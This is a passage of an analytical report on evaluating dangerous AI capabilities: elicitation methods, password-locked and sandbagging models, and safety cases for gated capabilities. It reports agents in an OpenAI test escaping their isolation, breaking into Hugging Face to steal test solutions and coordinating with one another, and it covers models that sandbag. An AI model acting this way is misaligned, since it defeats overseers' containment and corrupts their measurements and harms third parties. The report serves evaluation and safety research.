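OpenAI's second question rests on a common argument for open release. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, another one gives them nothing new, while legitimate users gain from it. In the earlier notation, C(a) would be no lower than C₀.

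The argument is sound as far as it goes, and Anthropic applies a version of it to gates. Its draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other factors. By that standard, the Amazon bypass was minor because weaker models could do the same things.

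The argument fails when the comparison models are as capable but harder to access. Suppose a developer wanted to publish weights with Mythos's exploit skills and pointed out that a rival's closed model was just as good. If a working gate kept anonymous attackers from using the rival's skills, publishing the weights would give them those skills for the first time. The developer should therefore use the rival's score when testers try to get past the gate. Open models should be compared at their ungated scores, since anyone can use them without a gate.

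A new open model can also add to what attackers can do even if its average score is similar to that of existing models. To use invented numbers, one open model might score 60 on finding a weakness and 30 on exploiting it, while a new one scores 30 and 60. Their averages are equal, but an attacker with both can get 60 on each step by using the better model for it. OpenAI found that other models matched gpt-oss on "most evaluations", but this doesn't show what gpt-oss added on the rest. A developer should compare a release with the best available model at every step of the attack, and should test combinations of models. Even a model that isn't the best at any step can help an attacker if it is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune.

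A further weakness is that a skill can "add little" and still be very dangerous. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have received a serious rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

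Attackers learned about Log4Shell, but so did defenders, who could find and fix the flaw. Today's low score reflects both changes. Defenders have no similarly quick way to protect people from a pathogen. If several open models could help a novice make a known pathogen, one more model might add little, but the skill would still be as dangerous as when it was rare.

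## How hard evaluators should try to draw a capability out

OpenAI's failure to train gpt-oss up to its High threshold was informative because the company had tried hard. The same result after an afternoon of prompting would have meant little. A failed test shows that one team, with its own prompts, tools and time, couldn't get a model to do something, but another team might still manage it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model exhibits a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't supply the skill, for example by including a French–English dictionary. One good prompt is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but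 to show that it doesn't, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Small details in a prompt can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how well a model might perform. The upper bound is the aim, but the score from any one attempt is only a lower bound, so evaluators have to close the gap with more effort or allow for it with a safety margin.

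### The usual steps

| Step | What it changes | Undoes suppression or adds skill? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off detectors and steering | Lets the model's own answers through | Undoes the gate |
| Use a helpful-only version | Removes most refusals | Undoes suppression that training put into the weights |
| Add tools and computing | Lets the model run code, reason longer and try again | Adds to what the whole system can do |
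| Fine-tune on a few examples | Adjusts the weights slightly | Mostly undoes suppression |
| Fine-tune on many examples | Adjusts the weights a lot | Can do both |

Switching off a gate takes a developer almost no effort and can't add capabilities, since the weights stay the same. Evaluators can then use a helpful-only version to get past open refusals, but it can miss less obvious kinds of suppression. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training models not to refuse was ineffective when the models had learned to give bad answers.

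Giving a model tools and computing power brings a test closer to real misuse, because an attacker can add the same tools, but it doesn't remove a gate. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) require at minimum that the model be able to reason step by step, use a command line and see the results, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window. METR also asks for basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. If several versions of a model exist, METR says evaluators should use the one that performs best, so a developer with both Fable and Mythos would test Mythos.

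METR sorts the remaining failures by how easy they are to fix. Spurious failures have a simple fix that works for nearly every task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably change. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR calls a failure a tradeoff if the fix would help on this task but might hurt performance on others, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Evaluators work on all three kinds using practice tasks. On the final test, they correct the spurious failures and leave the real ones uncorrected.

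A block by a classifier seems to belong in the same category as a refusal. METR lets evaluators fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Suppose an outside tester can't switch a classifier off and gets 30 successes, 20 real failures and 50 blocked runs (invented numbers). The model scores 30 percent if blocks count as failures and 80 percent if they count as successes. Its score without the classifier lies between the two. That score would be 60 percent if the blocked runs had succeeded as often as the others, but a classifier blocks the most dangerous-looking work first, so the tester has no good reason to assume that.

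### Telling recovery from teaching

Fine-tuning is the most powerful step and the hardest to interpret. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 27 percent on 400 four-option questions about software flaws, and an evaluator suspects that something is suppressing its knowledge. The evaluator fine-tunes it on sixteen worked answers about network security, another topic in the suppressed field. None of the sixteen contains an answer to a test question. The score rises to 67 percent, or 160 more correct answers.

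Sixteen examples could hardly have taught the model that much about software flaws. But they may have taught it something about the test, such as that the longest option is often right. To check, the evaluator gives the same training to a comparable model that never learned about computer security. That model's score rises from 26 to 34 percent. So about 8 points of the first model's 40-point gain could have come from teaching, and the other 32 are best explained as recovery.

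The evaluator then trains both models on another 5,000 examples, and they reach 74 and 52 percent. The comparison model is now learning the subject, so the first model's rise from 67 to 74 percent may well reflect new knowledge too. That makes 67 percent the better measure of what the suppression hid. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can obtain 5,000 examples should use 74 percent, because that attacker can use the skill whether it was hidden or newly learned.

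When no comparison model exists, the number of examples is a rough guide to whether a capability was recovered or newly learned. A score that jumps after a handful of examples and then levels off suggests recovery. A slow rise is ambiguous, since even a skill known to be present can take hundreds of examples to recover.

### Experiments with a known hidden skill

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden skill they can measure. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training a strong model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the skill without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

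The locked models hid their ability by imitating a weaker model. They had about seven billion parameters, and for most tasks the weaker model had one billion. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations weren't much better than four. MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. For explaining mistakes, fine-tuning on reference answers never recovered the full hidden performance, probably because reinforcement learning had made the model's hidden explanations better than the reference answers.

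The demonstrations didn't have to cover the whole test. Training on one category of mathematics problems unlocked the others, and similar training usually worked across MMLU subjects, though less evenly. This often held even when each subject had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had never locked did little. Taylor and colleagues later found the same thing, which is why the sixteen examples above had to come from the suppressed field. An evaluator who trains only on harmless topics to avoid dangerous material may recover nothing.

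The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real level, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from an early evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic used demonstrations from a previous Claude model. The problem gets worse as models improve, because people can't write perfect demonstrations of skills that no person has.

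Reinforcement learning can sometimes fill that gap, since it needs only a way to recognise good answers. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this fifty times. The method recovered most of the skill at writing code and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, and so it rarely produced a right answer to learn from. This suggests evaluators can elicit exploit-writing more reliably than advice on laboratory work, because a program can check an exploit in seconds.

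Password locks may be easier to undo than suppression that arises in other ways. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some tiny models to be locked from the start instead of adding the lock later, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the total was still small. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) also used password-locked models to study how well evaluators can recover a hidden capability.

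### When evaluators don't know which model is hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were locked. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested evaluators who did not know which models were locked. In their main game, a red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Two were sandbagging, which here means that they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models.

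The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging. The sandbagging models were hard to spot partly because they imitated the outputs of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but they also fired on the odd habits. In its summary of later research, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes still vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

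The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models on up to sixteen demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct demonstration from the affected test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because some honest models also improved.

That failure matters less for dangerous-capability tests than it seems, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how well the model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. If an honest model gains twenty points from one demonstration, an attacker can get those points too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a way to remove possible sandbagging, but they warn that ten models (including those from a practice game) and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee. They also expect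 it to be harder to elicit capabilities from models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that hold back on security reviews and similar safety work, which a human or a weaker model usually has to judge without knowing the right answers. Such an evaluator can't easily write the one correct demonstration that the best method requires.

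### What a password lock shows about a gate

A password lock is like a gate because the skill is intact and something about the input determines whether it appears. But the lock is in the weights, so an evaluator without the password has to train it away, while an operator can switch GUARD-IT off. When a developer tests its own gated model, turning the gates off reveals the skill, just as entering the password would. If elicitation reaches only 35 percent with the gate on and the model scores 70 percent with the gates off, the developer learns how much an outside tester would have missed.

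The password experiments are more useful for dealing with any suppression that remains after the gates are removed, which may come from old refusal training or a failed attempt at unlearning. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow unlearning as one way a developer could make a model sandbag by accident. A short round of training on correct examples from the dangerous field is an easy way to protect against this, and METR suggests first testing the whole evaluation procedure on a password-locked model.

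Neither experiment put a separate gate around the model, so they don't show whether a few examples would restore a skill while steering was still running. If a tester can fine-tune a hosted model but can't reach its gates, a low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the skill is absent.

### Testers' norms and access

METR offers its guidelines as reasoned guesses based on experience. Evaluators who follow them read every test run that fell short of the best score and explain why it failed. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to improve it. The example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines frames this as the question of whether another team could rapidly and predictably raise the score, which could apply to any evaluation.

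Industry guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes members' practices without setting rules. It treats proper elicitation as a condition for valid results. Developers may compare a new model with an older one they considered safe, test for particular skills that a novice lacks and would need to cause serious harm, or simulate large parts of an attack. Gates could distort all three methods, especially the comparison with an older model. If a classifier blocks half of the questions, a more capable model can score below its predecessor and seem safe. The Forum therefore tells evaluators to distinguish limits on capability from safety refusals.

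The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, using methods from careful prompting to external tools.

Developers' accounts show why the version of the model tested matters as much as the method. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 mixes ungated cyber scores with biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, which may be less capable than the finished model. OpenAI ran the cyber tests of GPT-5.6 Sol described below with fewer refusals than usual and without its product classifiers. Readers can't compare scores like these unless the developer says which version produced each one.

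Outside testers are limited by the access the developer gives them and by time. Even those who get a version without harmlessness training, as some of Anthropic's testers do, may not be allowed to fine-tune it. Taylor and colleagues' blue team used fine-tuning to restore the hidden skills. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, about ten days wasn't enough to fix the spurious failures. Small changes to the agent software were still producing large gains, so METR couldn't confidently say how capable the models might be.

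### The case against maximal effort

Elicitation is expensive. METR designed its protocol to be cheap relative to training a frontier model, but still expected it to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. The computing budget for each task should be at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. Results can vary a lot even with identical prompts, so evaluators need to repeat runs, which adds to the cost.

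An evaluator can limit this effort by stopping once a model crosses a threshold. Further elicitation would only show how far above the threshold the model is, which affects which safeguards it needs but not whether it needs them. Hard elicitation is most useful when a model seems to be just below the threshold. Even then, METR's protocol lets a developer that can't get a clear result treat the model as over the threshold, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1 for biological weapons.

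Critics can also object that a large laboratory may get results that no realistic attacker could match. METR aims to measure what people could reach with plausible further work on the model, rather than the absolute maximum. In its guidelines, it also warns against scores that are too high because the model has memorised solutions to the test. But an expensive result is still useful because it gives the developer some information about what the skill costs. If a skill appears only after a million dollars of computing, the developer can count it as present for a state and absent for a lone criminal. Developers who publish such a score should publish the budget with it.

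The most serious objection is that a model with its safeguards off can do harm during the test, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, used them to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents on separate tasks also exchanged messages through the internal service and pooled their discoveries.

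Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced cyber refusals and left out its product classifiers to estimate the models' maximum capability. Its later accounts describe several other missing protections. The last column of the table is a judgement about what the measurement required.

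| Safeguard | State during the test | Did the measurement need it off? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber work | Off | Yes, since they would have blocked the test tasks |
| Refusals of cyber requests | Reduced | Yes |
| The instructions and agent software used in products | Not used | Unclear |
| A second model that reviews risky actions | Not used | Probably not, if it stopped only actions outside the test |
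| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on these tests | No |
| Isolation from the internet | On, but the agents got around it | No |

The most telling omission is the monitoring, which wouldn't have lowered any score because it only observes the models. OpenAI estimates that the system it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 had already led staff to agents misusing the same internal service, but the on-call responders advised that the test didn't have to stop.

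It is harder to decide whether evaluators should keep the product instructions and agent software on. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, these made the models over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. Evaluators could keep them on if they don't affect the models' skill at the task itself. But if they also make a model give up sooner, the score would understate what the model could do for an attacker who stole the weights and ran it without them.

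Trying for a maximum score seems to have contributed to the incident. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the unauthorised activity. The test also included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An evaluator gains little from pressing an agent to continue with an impossible task, and the agent may start looking for answers elsewhere.

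Cheating also spoils the measurement, because a stolen solution doesn't show that the model could have solved the task. In this case the break-in was strong evidence of cyber capability, arguably better than the benchmark, but nobody should have to learn about a model's capability from a break-in.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated through September, still describes the July intrusion as the most severe such activity the company has identified from its models.

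The incident is a better argument for separating safeguards that hide a skill from those that contain a model than for testing with all the product's safeguards on. Evaluators have to switch off the first kind to get an ungated score, but they can keep isolation, monitoring and a reliable way to stop the test. Someone who holds the deployment view could point out that leaving the product's safeguards on would probably have prevented the incident, and OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the dangerous work. But that test would have measured the classifiers, and the company would have learned less about what a thief could do with the weights.

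OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, and it isolates high-risk tests more strictly. These measures make ungated testing more expensive, particularly for small outside groups. An evaluator who can't afford them can still treat the capability as present without running the test, but this risks imposing safeguards that the model doesn't need.

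## How a safety case should treat a gated capability

A developer that counts a gated capability as present but still wants to release the model has to explain why the release is acceptably safe, usually in a safety case. Safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain them from the start of a system's development until its retirement.

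A safety case starts with a top-level claim, for example that an assistant adds less than a certain amount of expected harm each year. The developer divides that claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The case also has to specify the setting in which the system will be used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that calls for a case that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A developer could therefore have a good case for offering a model as a hosted product but no case for releasing the same model as a download.

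### What an inability argument needs

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. For the misuse of a gated capability, the realistic options are the first two, inability and control. The control version is a safeguards argument, in which the developer accepts that the model could help someone do the harm and relies on measures that stop people from getting that help.

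In an inability argument, the developer makes the stronger claim that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches such an argument.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a developer could support such a claim for cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways a model could cause unacceptable harm, derives proxy tasks from them (tests that stand in for real attacks), defines the settings for those tests, and connects them to the results. If the danger is a novice breaking into a company's network, for example, the proxy task might be to break into a practice network, and the setting would include the model's tools and the number of attempts. The model's failure is good evidence of inability only if the practice network is no harder to break into than a real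 one and the setting is at least as favourable as any an attacker could arrange.

A test with the gate on doesn't meet the condition about the setting, because an attacker may get around the gate. Blocked requests don't count as failures either, because they aren't attempts. So a gated score can't support an inability argument about the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their hypothetical developer finds that the assistant gives meaningful help with its safeguards off, which rules out an inability argument however good the safeguards are.

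A developer who claims that a gated system is unable to help needs evidence that the gate resists attack, that nobody will switch it off and that users can't reach the weights. A safeguards argument needs the same evidence. A supporter of the deployment view could reasonably say that a system with a good enough gate is unable to help, since a safety case is about a system in a setting. But the label "inability" only makes it easier to leave out some of the evidence.

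Clymer and colleagues separate "gating" a capability, in which they include refusal training, from "shaping" it by curating the training data or unlearning. Only shaping could in principle remove the capability and so support an inability argument, and then only to the extent that serious attempts to recover the capability have failed.

### Counting the gate twice

If a model did badly on a capability test because a classifier was on, the test result and the classifier are not independent safeguards. Suppose a developer argues that serious misuse requires two failures: the test was wrong to find the model incapable, and the classifier fails. Assume, for illustration, that each has a 10 percent chance. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 percent. But a jailbreak that gets past the classifier also gives access to the capability the test missed, so the true chance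 is about 10 percent.

This error can be hard to spot when the two claims are in different documents. A capability report might put the model below a threshold because of its gated score, so the developer keeps its ordinary security. A deployment report might then list the classifier as an extra precaution. Each document seems reasonable by itself, but the developer has left dangerous weights under ordinary security, and anyone who steals them can run them without the classifier.

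To avoid the error, developers should measure ability with the gate off and credit the gate once, when they estimate the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's distinction between inherent and residual risk has this structure. A classifier can block an answer and also record the attempt so that the developer can ban the account. But the developer should credit the ban only for attempts the classifier detects, because a jailbreak it misses leads to neither a block nor a ban.

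### A limited claim for named attackers

A developer who has measured how much it costs to get past a gate could make a narrower claim than inability, such as that no novice with public access and less than $30,000 can get the dangerous skill out of the product within nine months. In the earlier notation, the claim is that S(a, b) plus a safety margin is below the threshold for that actor and budget.

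A claim like this can be true and useful, but it describes what certain people can do with a product, and it holds only as long as the gate does. Anyone who has the weights must do some work to recover a skill removed by filtering, but no work to recover one that is only gated. A safety case should therefore treat the limited claim as the conclusion of a safeguards argument.

To support a claim that the gate keeps the capability from named attackers, the developer would need testers with at least as much skill, time and money as those attackers. The testers would have to attack the same gate that customers will face. They would also have to run the capability test using any jailbreak they found, since some jailbreaks make the model less capable. The developer would also need a safety margin for attacks that nobody has tried.

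Even good evidence of this kind covers only the first attacker to succeed, who may then publish the jailbreak for others to use. The number of people looking for a jailbreak matters as well as each person's budget. The developer therefore needs to watch for jailbreaks being sold or shared, and its claim should lapse when a working one appears.

### Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote their example safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant that customers use through an API. Its safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, account bans, a bounty for reporting jailbreaks and daily updates to fix known ones. These must stop novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The case excludes other routes to harm by claiming that the assistant can raise risk above the limit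 only by helping novices along one pathway.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. They can rephrase requests, split them up and take them in any order, which makes their task easier than a real attacker's. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards, and then plots a curve for each red teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent.

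During this test, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost their accounts and adds time to their scores instead of banning them. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, which determines how much time to add.

The next step is to convert time into risk. Let p(t) be a novice's chance of success after working for time t. Experts estimate this curve for novices without the assistant and, from dangerous-capability tests, for novices using it without safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests per month and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) months, the curve with safeguards satisfies

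p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer, and some attackers give up first. To get the expected harm, the developer averages the chance of success over how long attackers are willing to work, then multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success. Subtracting the harm expected without the assistant leaves the assistant's contribution. (The paper's formula for that baseline contains the curve for the assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.)

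Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year, each success causes $50 million of damage, and the developer's limit is $50 million of added harm a year. Red teamers find that every month of useful work with the assistant takes two more months of evading its safeguards. Nine months with safeguards therefore yield as much useful work as three months without them.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Success without the assistant | Success with it, safeguards off | Success with it, safeguards on |
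| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10 | 2% | 20% | 5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.8 |

The expected harm is $10 million without the assistant, $205 million with an unprotected assistant and $40 million with a protected one. The protected assistant adds $30 million, which is within the limit, while the unprotected one would add $195 million.

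The same table shows what happens if the developer counts the gate twice. Suppose its experts estimated the "safeguards off" column from tests in which the gate was on, and wrote down 0, 1 and 5 percent. Applying the delay again would lower the nine-month figure to 1 percent and the others to zero. The expected harm would then be $5 million, half the figure without any assistant, which would wrongly imply that releasing a dangerous model prevents attacks.

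The result also depends heavily on the experts' guesses. If news of a helpful assistant doubled the number of attempts to 200, the expected harm would rise to $80 million and the assistant would add $70 million, which is over the limit. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts and admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious values for all of them. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It may be most useful for getting developers to write their guesses down so that reviewers can dispute them.

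The case is weakest on whether the safeguards will stay in place. As evidence, the imaginary developer cites its own procedures and the judgment that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That might be reasonable for novices, but it doesn't cover a state that steals the weights or a mistake by the developer's own staff.

### Monitoring and expiry

After release, many more people look for ways around the gate, so the hypothetical developer keeps its red team working for as long as the product is available. The red team can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. Whenever it finds a faster method, E(r) falls and the developer recalculates the risk. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

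Clymer and colleagues justify that month with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Risk rises gradually, because attackers still need weeks or months of work to succeed. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that responds within one month is in time. This reasoning fails for attacks that take only days, which they leave as an open problem. These probably include some cyberattacks, since a model that can write a working exploit may leave the attacker little else to do.

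Some of this monitoring already exists. In May 2025, Anthropic described stronger classifiers that look for jailbreaks offline, along with outside contractors who watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is mildly reassuring about the gates on those models, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed.

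### The August change to Fable 5

A safety case can also expire because the developer changes the gate on purpose. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Users complained, and some reported that harmless requests had stopped a session in the middle of a task, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the less capable model.

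Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical work. It still passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, including those from legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes changes to the classifier but none to the model's abilities. Anthropic also acknowledges there that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. An inability argument was therefore never available for this model, though a gated biology score from June could have made one look plausible.

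Anthropic says that to make the change, it rewrote the rules separating permitted from blocked content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new data. It then verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't include a miss rate or how long testers needed to get past the new version.

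The 85 percent figure measures convenience and is weak evidence about safety. If 20 of 1,000 blocked requests are dangerous and 850 of the 1,000 now get through, those 850 could all be harmless or could include all 20 dangerous ones. The safety case needs the number of dangerous requests that get through, which can't be calculated from a percentage of all fallbacks.

Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, which is one reason to want that number. A gate that blocks nearly all biology is hard to get past this way because it blocks ordinary research too. A narrower gate has to distinguish between the two. Fable still blocks professional research, so the new opening for attackers is to disguise requests as medical or educational questions, and red teamers should concentrate on those.

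The change may still have been safe, because the old gate blocked a wide margin of harmless content and Anthropic may have removed only part of that margin. But June's red-team results came from a stricter gate, so they can't serve as a cautious estimate of the risk under August's gate. A developer that loosens a gate needs new results before the release, while one that makes a gate stricter and changes nothing else can still treat the old results as a reasonable upper limit on the risk.

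### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

A week later, on August 14, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026). The report covers events up to July 15, about three weeks before the biology gate changed. Anthropic uses it much like a safety case, to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though it isn't formally one. Its conclusions about chemical and biological weapons depend on what the models can do, on safeguards and on security.

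The claim about ability concerns novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help relevant attackers but don't meet its threshold. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Under the old wording, the same finding might have meant that the models met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help. A developer making an ability claim therefore needs to state which version of the threshold it used, because it can change the result by rewording the threshold, much as it can by adjusting a gate.

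This is also the claim that gated results could distort most. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concludes that the equivalent finding for a later model depends mostly on red teaming. Experts and non-experts worked with the model, which did not show enough strategic judgment, original thinking and well-calibrated technical advice. But refusals tended to lower Mythos 5.1's red-teaming results, and only some of the tests used a helpful-only version. To the extent that the finding relies on sessions with a model that still refused, it treats refusals as a lack of ability.

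For known weapons, Anthropic makes no comparable claim that its models can't help. It acts as if its best models can, so its argument depends on classifiers, vetting and fixing jailbreaks. According to the August report, the blocking classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

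A setting meant for internal use turned off both the classifiers and the logging that would have revealed the problem, so no one had to defeat the classifiers. Counting blocking and logging as independent layers would have been the same error as counting one gate twice. The hole also contradicted the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, a kind of claim that Clymer and colleagues' case does little to support. Thousands of hours of red teaming on the public product couldn't have found the hole.

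Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read the 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that no disaster was under way, but it doesn't show that the arrangement was safe, since a competent attacker could have gained access by applying for the job. Anthropic concludes that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

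The company also corrected its February report, which had rated this risk as very low without considering the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low. So a safety case can be wrong from the day it is published because it leaves out a group of users, even if every test result in it is accurate.

Security is the remaining support, and the only one that applies to a thief. In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to get an API key, and for about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it couldn't have done if they had stolen the weights. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic still protects the weights at ASL-3, the third level on its own scale, although the models have become much more capable. The best-resourced attackers are the most likely to attempt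 both a theft and a novel weapon. For them, the case depends on the ability claim and on security, and the classifiers add little.

By mid-August, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report. A reviewer with access to the internal evidence could check whether the findings about ability came from models that still refused, and whether other groups of users bypass the classifiers.

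### Conditions the case should state

A safety case should make clear when it stops applying. For a gated capability, it should state at least the following conditions.

| Condition | What to state | What voids the case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Every group that can reach the model, including contractors and staff, and which gates each group faces | A new group or route, a fine-tuning service, or theft or release of the weights |
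| Budget | The skill, time and money of the attackers it covers, and what they can get from other tools | A published jailbreak, or a much cheaper attack |
| Gate version | The classifiers, their rules and settings, the fallback model and all exemptions | Any loosening, or any traffic that bypasses the gate |
| Ability | The model and threshold versions, the tools used, and how testers dealt with refusals | New weights, better elicitation or a reworded threshold |
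| Monitoring | What the developer records, who reviews it and how quickly they can restrict access | Missing logs, or a response slower than the case assumes |

The row on gate versions may seem demanding because developers adjust classifiers often. Anthropic warns that its cyber classifiers might change in response to feedback and experience. A developer could keep the work manageable by running a standard set of attacks before each change, and a full red-team exercise only when a change allows a new kind of request. Fable's August update would have needed the full exercise.

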